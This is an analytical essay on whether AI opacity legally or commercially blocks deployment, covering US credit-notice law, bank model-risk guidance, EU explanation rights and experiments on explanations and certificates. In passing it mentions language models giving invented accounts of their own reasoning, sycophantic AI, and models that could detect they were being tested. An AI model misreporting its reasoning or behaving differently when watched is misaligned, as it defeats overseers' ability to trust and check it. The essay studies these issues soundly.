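The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give applicants the reasons they were refused credit. This makes mortgage lending a good test of Amodei's claim that opacity is "literally a legal blocker". A lender can't legally use a model so opaque that nobody can give accurate reasons for its refusals. But giving those reasons requires much less than understanding the model's internals, so a lender can legally use a model that nobody fully understands. Some lenders already use machine learning and give the required reasons.

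### What lenders must tell refused applicants

The duty applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms or declines to raise a limit. The lender must state its principal reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, a lender can't give a missed qualifying score as a reason. It must name the factors it actually counted. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must say so, even if the applicant may not see how that relates to repaying a loan.

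However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The duty therefore requires much less than Amodei's phrase "legally required to be explainable" suggests.

Congress required lenders to explain their decisions mainly because it expected this to reduce discrimination and wanted applicants to learn how to improve their chances or correct a mistake in their file.

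The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular that interprets the law. Under the circular, a lender may not use an algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and the algorithm's complexity is no excuse. In a footnote, the bureau acknowledged that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, which only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

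In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau warned lenders against simply checking whichever box comes closest on its sample form. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of what the customer buys would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's new policy is to reissue lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens. Lenders no longer have the circular's official warning about poor approximations, but they must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026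 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

### One refusal, from score to reasons

Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to predict the chance that a borrower will default, and refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 8 per cent. The numbers here are invented. An applicant has high debts and several late payments, but is otherwise typical of the people the lender approves. To find the reasons for the prediction, an analyst runs the model four times: with the applicant's own figures, with a typical approved borrower's debts, with that borrower's late-payment record, and with both.

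| Which of the applicant's own figures the model receives | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither debts nor late payments | 4% |
| Debts only | 7% |
| Late payments only | 6% |
| Both | 12% |

The applicant scores 12 per cent, so the lender refuses. The two problems together add 8 percentage points, more than the 3 and 2 they add separately, so the analyst needs a way to divide the 8 points between them. Shapley values do this by adding the two facts in each possible order and averaging the increase that each one causes:

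$$\text{debts: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(7-4)+(12-6)\big] = 4.5$$

$$\text{late payments: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-4)+(12-7)\big] = 3.5$$

The lender then translates the result into a notice that gives two principal reasons: debts too high for the applicant's income, and recent late payments. The notice doesn't have to include the score, the 4.5 points or the fact that the two problems made each other worse.

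An applicant might find it more useful to know what would have changed the decision. With a typical borrower's debts, this applicant would have scored 6 per cent and got the loan. With a clean payment record, the score would have been 7 per cent, also low enough. Regulation B doesn't require these counterfactual explanations, but Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Managing explanations* that such explanations may suit ordinary customers better than technical ones.

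In this example, the lender can also change the reasons without changing the model. Suppose the analyst compares the applicant with a typical applicant, who also has late payments, instead of a typical approved borrower. The starting point is now 6 per cent. Because both have late payments, the debts account for the whole rise to 12 per cent, and the notice gives only one reason. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, so the lender would have to defend this comparison. Choosing whom to compare the applicant with is a judgement that better interpretability wouldn't settle, because the analyst already knows exactly what the model does in all four cases.

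An accurate explanation can also hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A lender could truthfully cite a short rental history in a denial notice even if that record mattered mainly because it stood in for the applicant's race. The applicant would learn which factor counted, but detecting the discrimination would require comparing many applicants.

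### What remains blocked for language models

The method in the example works on any model with a fixed list of inputs, however complicated the model's calculations are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk. Opacity by itself therefore doesn't prevent lenders from using machine learning.

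A lender would find it harder to comply with the rules if a language model decided mortgages by itself. Suppose the model reads an applicant's whole file, including bank statements and letters from an employer, and recommends refusal. A ranking of which of the file's thousands of words mattered most might put "contract" on page 12 at the top, which isn't a reason an applicant can use. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, an appealing explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. One model, for example, claimed to have carried the one in a sum it had worked out differently.

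Randomness also makes a refusal harder to explain. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers. If a lender runs an application ten times and gets six refusals and four approvals, the applicant's debts don't explain why the lender acted on a refusal rather than an approval. The lender can remove most of this randomness with a setting, but it still has to find the reasons for the answer the model then gives.

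Amodei is right about mortgage decisions, because a lender would break the law if it let a language model refuse applications and couldn't establish the model's real reasons. But a simpler approach is to have the language model extract the applicant's income and debts from the documents, and have an ordinary scoring model make the decision. The lender then takes its reasons from the scoring model. If the language model misreads a payslip, the notice will wrongly give low income as the reason, and an applicant who spots the error can challenge it. The notice duty doesn't apply when a language model answers customers' questions or drafts letters, because neither is a credit decision.

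The legal barrier in mortgages blocks only one way of using a language model, which is letting it make the lending decision. Removing the barrier would speed deployment only if that were much better than letting the model extract the figures, and Amodei offers no evidence that it is.

Mechanistic interpretability could help with the blocked use. If the model's stated reason for refusing a loan was high debt, researchers could test whether its features for debt had produced the refusal, which is the check on post-hoc explanations that the CFPB wanted. But tracing was slow in 2025 even for short prompts, and a mortgage file may run to hundreds of pages. Someone would also have to turn the resulting map into a few principal reasons, and lenders have cheaper ways to comply.

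### What bank supervisors ask

Unlike refused applicants, supervisors want a bank to know when its models will fail, because bad models can lose the bank money. US agencies set out their expectations in 2011 guidance on model risk management (how banks build, test and control the models they rely on) and replaced that guidance in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies ask these banks to check that a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happens, and keep monitoring it. Examining the theory behind the design may be impractical for some models, so the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models instead. A bank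 can therefore use interpretability to satisfy the guidance but is not required to.

The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model, with extra controls, before it has finished validating it.

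The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It mentions interpretability for conventional models, where post-hoc methods often suffice, but doesn't apply to the language models that mechanistic interpretability researchers have concentrated on.

As part of the same revision, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 2021 handbook on model risk, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The handbook had told examiners to look at explainability. For models whose design was hard to assess, it called for a judgement on whether they were explainable enough for their use. If opacity had been holding back some models at national banks, the agency reduced that obstacle by changing its own documents, without anyone having to learn more about how the models work.

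In November, the OCC issued a separate document on generative AI. *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the administration's new term for AI, is a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. It lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when rating a use's risk, along with others such as how much the system does on its own and whether the bank can reverse its actions. The OCC suggests basing the rating on the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight rather than on technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

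Examiners can't enforce the OCC's AI guidance for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the guidance does nothing about models that refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. "How can a bank claim its processes are credible?" asked the group's director of AI, quoted in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles refused applicants to reasons, so the group is partly asking supervisors to check that banks give them.

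Supervisors are still scrutinising banks' use of AI, even though the guidance is weak. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI, and lawyers' advice that mortgage brokers should expect the same. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have also prepared to examine AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. A bank may hold back a model because it expects awkward questions, even if no rule forbids the model.

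Other countries' supervisors go further on paper. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared several sets of guidance.

| Country | Guidance | What it asks of banks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) | Understand a model's merits and limits and tell its users; count poor explainability as a source of complexity |
| Canada | Guideline E-23, in its 2023 draft | Have validators make sure that the relevant people can understand the model |
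| Japan | Principles for model risk management (2021) | Validate bought models with the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates | Model management standards (2022) | Treat a bought model as unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it |

The rule in the Emirates comes closest to a ban on language models. Banks generally buy these models because they can't afford to build them, and nobody fully understands how the models work. If supervisors applied the rule literally, this opacity would prevent banks there from using the models, and no existing interpretability tool could solve the problem. In Japan, a bank can comply by doing its best with what the seller provides.

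The British and Canadian documents fall between these two. Canada's final guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers AI models. Neither document tells banks which technique to use, so a bank has to persuade its supervisor that the right people understand the model well enough for the job. The British regulator describes explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, so a catalogue of a model's features wouldn't meet that description until someone had summarised it.

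Mechanistic interpretability also needs access that most banks lack. Researchers can't trace a model's computation without its activations, and a bank that uses a closed model through the developer's service never receives them. The developer would have to do the work and report the findings, giving the bank another supplier assurance that it could do little to check.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say Anthropic's circuit tracing offers a glimpse into a language model, but they give no example of a bank using it to satisfy a supervisor. The methods they describe as in use, such as Shapley values and LIME, are older.

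### Proposals to accept less explanation

*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, contains the clearest official argument that opacity hinders AI adoption. It argues that banks are wary of models whose workings they don't know. It also cites an industry survey in which explainability was the issue that financial institutions raised most often with regulators. Raising an issue takes little effort, but the result fits the Cambridge finding that supervisors press for explanations more than firms do.

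Under existing rules, a bank may have to explain a model more thoroughly because the model is hard to explain. Supervisors ask for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and an opaque model used for important decisions will usually get a high risk rating. According to the Swiss banking-law site CDBF, strict rules "effectively prohibit the most advanced AI models".

Better explanations would be one solution, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that current techniques are good enough. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, or change drastically after a small change to the input. A dishonest firm can also design a model so that its explanations look harmless. There is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct.

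They therefore suggest that supervisors sometimes grant a waiver, letting a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to justify the extra complexity, for example by testing the model against simpler rivals in very different scenarios. In return, it would accept other safeguards, such as outside tests of whether the model's outputs stay stable, monitoring by staff who can overrule the model, and automatic circuit breakers that stop it in extreme conditions. If a mistake could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

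The paper proposes tighter limits on models that calculate a bank's required capital. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain kinds of loan, or raise the minimum capital requirement that a model can produce. These limits would cap the damage from an undetected flaw.

A waiver would allow opaque models to be used without making them easier to understand. Interpretability would then have little to do with the speed of deployment, and critics would have to object to the substitute safeguards instead. Whether those safeguards justified trust in the models would depend on how well stability tests and human overseers catch the errors that matter. Stability tests alone could miss some of these errors, since a model can be perfectly stable and still be consistently wrong about one group of borrowers.

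In 2025 the international association of insurance supervisors proposed that supervisors could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. This is closer to what the critics fear, since an insurer might then deploy a model because it had installed an explanation tool, whether or not the explanations were faithful. The association anticipates this problem. It wants supervisors to recognise the tools' limits, and says insurers should consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools are weak. Its paper is advice to supervisors and doesn't show that any insurer gained permission this way.

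### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's right to an explanation covers more than credit decisions. Under its AI Act of 2024, people seriously affected by a decision made with a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output properly.

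The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date for uses such as credit scoring to December 2027. These duties don't yet bind European lenders, so opacity under the Act is at most a future barrier that they can anticipate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

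In the earlier loan example, this could mean telling the applicant that either lower debts or a clean payment record would have brought approval. The lender can find this out by rerunning the model with different figures, without looking inside it. A complete mechanistic description might fail the court's test because the applicant couldn't understand it. The explanation also has to describe what really happened, so a language model's invented account of its own reasoning would fail too.

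### Frontier models and defence

Laws aimed at the most advanced models could require interpretability, for instance by forbidding release until a developer had scanned the model for signs of deception. Amodei opposes such a mandate for now because he says the practice is too undeveloped to regulate and it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He prefers a law that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thinks this would let companies learn from one another and show the public which of them behave more responsibly.

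California's SB 53, passed in 2025, largely follows an approach that Anthropic suggested to the state. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to interpret their models, so they can comply with behavioural tests alone, and the law creates no barrier to deployment that interpretability could remove. A developer may still describe its interpretability work in the documents it has to publish. Readers could take that as a sign of safety, even though the law sets no standard for the quality of that work.

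The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 links interpretability to deployment more directly. It says that developers don't understand the inner workings of frontier models well, and that the resulting unpredictability makes the models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

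The plan makes official policy of much the same hope that the Federation of American Scientists had. But it doesn't set a level of understanding that a model must reach before the armed forces may deploy it. So the plan doesn't bar commanders from using opaque systems, and a developer with excellent interpretability tools gains no permission that its rivals lack.

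## Experiments on whether explanations and certificates raise trust

Unlike surveys and adoption records, experiments can show whether an explanation makes the same person trust the same system more, because researchers control who sees an explanation and whether the AI's answer is right. In some experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's advice, including its wrong advice, and in others they made no difference. In two studies of stock decisions, people followed the AI less when they could see how it worked.

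### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Jacovi and Miller proposed a causal test under which trust is unwarranted if it stays the same when a model gets worse. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *When AI Persuades*. They gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, along with an AI's answer and a short written explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote the explanations for right and wrong answers in the same set of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

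Participants based their trust on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. Average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants relied on their own knowledge in only a fifth to a quarter of cases, but they were then much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, with average trust of 4.47 and 5.76 respectively. They also rated their trust in wrong answers about one point higher when the questions were hard than when they were easy.

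The most convincing explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well.

People who relied on the explanations couldn't use them to spot the errors. But every answer came with an explanation, so the study doesn't show that explanations raised trust in wrong answers. The researchers also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand. Few people would keep using a product that was wrong three-quarters of the time. The average of 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants may have been closer to undecided than convinced.

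Experts competing to win were much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments with AI teammates. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7 per cent of the time.

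Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations, such as their length and the coherence of their reasoning. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 per cent accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72 per cent). The team's choice depended more on surface features such as quotations, whose presence predicted it with 70 per cent accuracy. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors of both.

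A developer who tuned explanations to win users' agreement might therefore add quotations without changing the reasoning, which is close to what Lipton feared in 2018. But the study doesn't show that quotations caused anyone to choose an answer, because the explanations came from 16 AI systems and the researchers didn't vary them at random. When teams revised an answer, they cited an explanation as the reason in only 4.4 per cent of decisions, and agreement between the AIs in 55 per cent.

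### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Earlier studies had reported that explanations help people make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) criticised many of these studies for using an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's advice and explanations. The AI alone was 87 per cent accurate, so people would have done better still by letting it decide.

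When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who followed the AI in a random half of cases would be right about 69 per cent of the time, and someone who followed it in a random 70 per cent of cases would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer to a logic question.

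People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to this gain. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. This supports the critics, because the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice without making them better at judging it.

In a pilot with 150 people, explanations that highlighted the evidence for both verdicts led to less overreliance on the AI than explanations that highlighted only the evidence for the AI's verdict. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

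Models simple enough to read have had similar problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate house prices and reported in 2021 that transparent models did not help them spot the models' errors. In figures that Bansal and colleagues took from that study, people working alone were off by an average of $331,000, the model by $200,000, and people who saw the model's estimate by $232,000. Seeing the estimate made people much more accurate, but on average their changes to it made it less accurate.

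Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from the advice of a biased model. A more recent study of brain imaging, described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), similarly found that detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that the field needs a new approach, so it emphasises failures like this one.

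Since Bansal and colleagues' experiment, researchers have sometimes found the same effect and sometimes none. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that tools for exploring explanations raised people's trust and understanding, but also their overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared advice alone with advice explained by the main features behind it, by similar examples, or by both. It found no evidence that any explanation improved reliance.

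*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision. Explanations that gave a range of values made people rely on the AI more than no explanation did, but those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The ranges increased reliance only when participants could see all the information about a case. When the researchers hid important facts, people relied on the AI in most cases with or without an explanation. People with little else to go on may follow the AI anyway, so an explanation has less room to increase their reliance.

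### Explanations that people can check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking easier.

A simple version of the idea, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability $p$, a right answer earns a reward $B$, and checking takes effort that the person values at $c$. If checking always reveals and corrects an error, it is worthwhile when

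$$pB > c.$$

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a person earns $1 for a correct answer. Checking the AI's answer is then worth 20 cents, so a person who would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort will accept the answer unchecked. Checking would become worthwhile if a clearer explanation made it easy enough that the person would pay only 15 cents to avoid it, or if the reward rose to $2.

The researchers tested this in five studies, in which 731 people in total looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones. Overreliance also fell more when the explanation was easier to understand, and it fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

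This may account for some of the earlier failures. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing calories for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as judging the whole meal, so people had little reason to use it.

Most explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze. A loan officer who learns that debts counted most against an applicant still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Findings from mechanistic interpretability, such as a trace of a model's computation, are even harder to check, and an ordinary user could check the answer far more easily in some other way. Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning implies that these findings would not reduce users' overreliance unless someone turned them into something simple to verify.

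How easily people could check the evidence may also explain why citations helped in one 2026 study and misled in the other. Gor and colleagues found that teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues in the question, which players could check against the text in front of them. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study saw references to outside publications and statistics. Anyone who didn't look these up saw what seemed to be evidence but couldn't judge it.

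Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, one such measure made participants wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Measures of this kind led people to follow fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design based on users' preferences could easily pick one that makes them more likely to accept mistakes.

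### When seeing the workings lowers use

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The employees in the experiment decided how many of each product to send to each shop, and the experiment tested whether they would follow an algorithm they could understand.

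Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that for half of the decisions, employees got recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and performed better with it.

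Interviews with 14 people at the company suggested why. Employees thought they understood the simple rule, so when it recommended something surprising, they made up an explanation for what had gone wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", and it led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Employees couldn't question the machine-learning model in the same way, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

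This is evidence that explanation doesn't always raise use, but the two algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. Employees may have followed the machine-learning model because their colleagues had vouched for it, and they might have followed it just as often if it had come with an explanation.

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same algorithm for everyone who received AI advice. Their 609 participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. A control group had no AI. The other groups received the AI's recommendation in 30 rounds, after making their own estimate, and differed in what they knew about the AI.

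| What participants knew about the AI | Rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% |
| How it worked, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both the reasoning and the steps | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, next to their own | 48.2% |

People with the full explanation followed the AI nearly 10 percentage points less often than people who knew almost nothing about it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drop for people who saw only the steps could be. The explanation seems to have made participants think they could work out a better order themselves. They were usually wrong, since only 8.5 per cent of all participants earned more than the AI. On average, they could have made about 10 per cent more profit by always following its recommendations.

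In both studies, the people who overruled the AI were rejecting good advice, so explanations can slow the use of AI without making it safer.

A retailer can clarify a system's results instead of its workings. IESE Insight describes how managers at the clothing chain Zara often overrode a tool that recommended sale prices. Zara then gave them clearer feedback on their actual revenue, and the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more.

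Opacity may discourage patients from relying on AI more than it discourages shop managers. Harvard Business Review's *For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it* reports research in which people were reluctant to rely on medical AI because they saw its decisions as a black box. They also wrongly thought they understood how human doctors make decisions. Altintas and colleagues cite related research in which greater transparency increased reliance on AI for clinical diagnosis. Patients may differ from managers because they have no judgment of their own to defend, such as a manager's estimate of tomorrow's bread sales.

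### Certificates and seals

Legislators usually can't check a company's claim to understand its model, so the claim works more like a certificate than an explanation. Experiments with certificates may therefore be better evidence about false assurance than experiments with explanations.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. Three groups had an automated adviser. One read nothing about checks on it, another read that TÜV, a German certification body best known for inspecting cars, had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would work correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser with a professional certificate.

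| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no checks mentioned | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, mathematically proved | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly affected trust or the amount invested. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than without any checks, but individual investments varied so widely that this could be chance. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, the proof could have changed the average investment by anything from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase, so the study can't rule out a commercially useful benefit.

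The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although they had learned very little about how it chose investments. This resembles the false sense of understanding that Ségerie warned about, but here it didn't lead people to trust the adviser more.

Advertising might have a stronger effect, because the researchers told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and few companies would include that warning. The experiment also used imaginary money.

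Tausch and colleagues cite older experiments in which seals on shopping websites raised trust, and others in which labels made no difference. A 2024 study of certification labels for AI found no effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one explanation for the mixed results: labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they already trust or strongly distrust. If that is right, an audit would help an unknown supplier more than the developer of a famous chatbot.

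People can also misread what a seal certifies. In a 1999 study that Tausch and colleagues cite, the WebTrust seal certified an online shop's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. A bank could make the same mistake by taking a supplier's data security certificate as evidence that the supplier's model is accurate.

### Stated trust and actual use

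In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call the relationship moderate, but it means that explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

The correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may also rate it as easier to understand. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the analysis focused on AI that doesn't generate text or images. It also doesn't distinguish warranted trust from misplaced trust. It supports the claim that trust and explainability tend to go together, but provides little evidence about whether explanations speed deployment.

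People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how often they follow it. In the bread shop experiment, half of the participants faced fairly steady demand and half faced demand that varied widely from day to day. With unpredictable demand, people followed the AI more often (48 per cent of rounds, against 38 per cent) but said they trusted it less afterwards (3.8 out of 7, against 4.8). They may have followed it because they doubted their own estimates even more than they doubted the AI.

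*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment with 2,610 people. Participants used a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a label identifying it only as an AI, and others saw a sycophancy warning, with or without a description of the harm sycophancy could do.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the AI's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 moves an average person from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of the unlabelled group. The warnings did even less to reduce the AI's influence on people who took its advice. If warnings can lower trust without changing behaviour much, a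 reassuring certificate might also raise trust without increasing use much.

### From one answer to a purchase or a rule

None of these experiments tested regulators, legislators or purchasing departments. Most measured whether people accepted a particular piece of advice from a system someone else had already chosen for them. This is good evidence about overreliance on systems already in use, but the effect on a company's decision to buy a system can be the opposite.

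Suppose 100 firms use a model to order stock, and each makes 100 decisions. If staff follow the model 45 per cent of the time, it determines 4,500 decisions. Now suppose a full explanation persuades 20 more firms to buy the model but, as in the bread shop, leads staff to follow it only 36 per cent of the time. The model then determines 4,320 decisions, 4 per cent fewer than before, even though a fifth more firms use it.

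*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) separates trust in an AI system from trust in the person or company that deploys it, whose interests may conflict with those of the people affected. A regulator has a different task from a user, and must judge both the system as a whole and the company's honesty about it. A persuasive explanation of one loan refusal helps little with either judgment.

Shen argues that people can judge whether to trust a model if they can run it whenever they like, and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A regulator with that access could test the model's behaviour instead of relying on the company's explanations. These tests would be less reliable if the model could detect that it was being tested.

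Institutions are partly protected from the mistakes individual users make because they can hire specialists and spend weeks on a decision. They also have more to lose than an experiment participant earning a few dollars, which should lead them to check more carefully if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right. But a bank that rents a closed model can't check claims about the model's internals, however careful it is.

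In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, teams drafted their AI teammates before each round, which is the closest these experiments come to a purchasing decision. Teams knew nothing about the systems at first and learned by watching them play. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked the eight systems matched the systems' points quite well, with a correlation of 0.76, but the match was weaker online. Teams also became much better at picking the right AI teammate when their two disagreed, going from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds.

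A purchasing department can get similar feedback on common mistakes from a trial. If a chatbot misreads one invoice in twenty, the accounts team will notice within days, however reassuring the supplier's explanation was. A regulator worried about a rare catastrophe may see no failures before it has to decide, so it is much less likely to discover that an explanation or certificate has misled it.

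## Explanations, audits and certificates as commercial products

A company that doesn't trust an AI system can pay someone to inspect, explain, certify or insure it. Most of these products are based on behavioural tests and paperwork. The market for white-box evidence is smaller because collecting it requires access to a model's internals. Sellers of this evidence promise better models at least as much as more trustworthy ones.

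| Product | Typical buyer | What the buyer receives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability platform | A company that trains or adapts its own models | Tools to inspect, change and monitor a model | White-box |
| Explanation software for lending | A bank or credit union | Reasons for each refusal | Mostly reruns of the model with altered inputs |
| Certificate for an AI agent | The company that sells the agent | A pass against a published standard | Behavioural tests and paperwork |
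| Certificate for a company's procedures | A developer or supplier | Confirmation that it manages AI in a set way | Paperwork |
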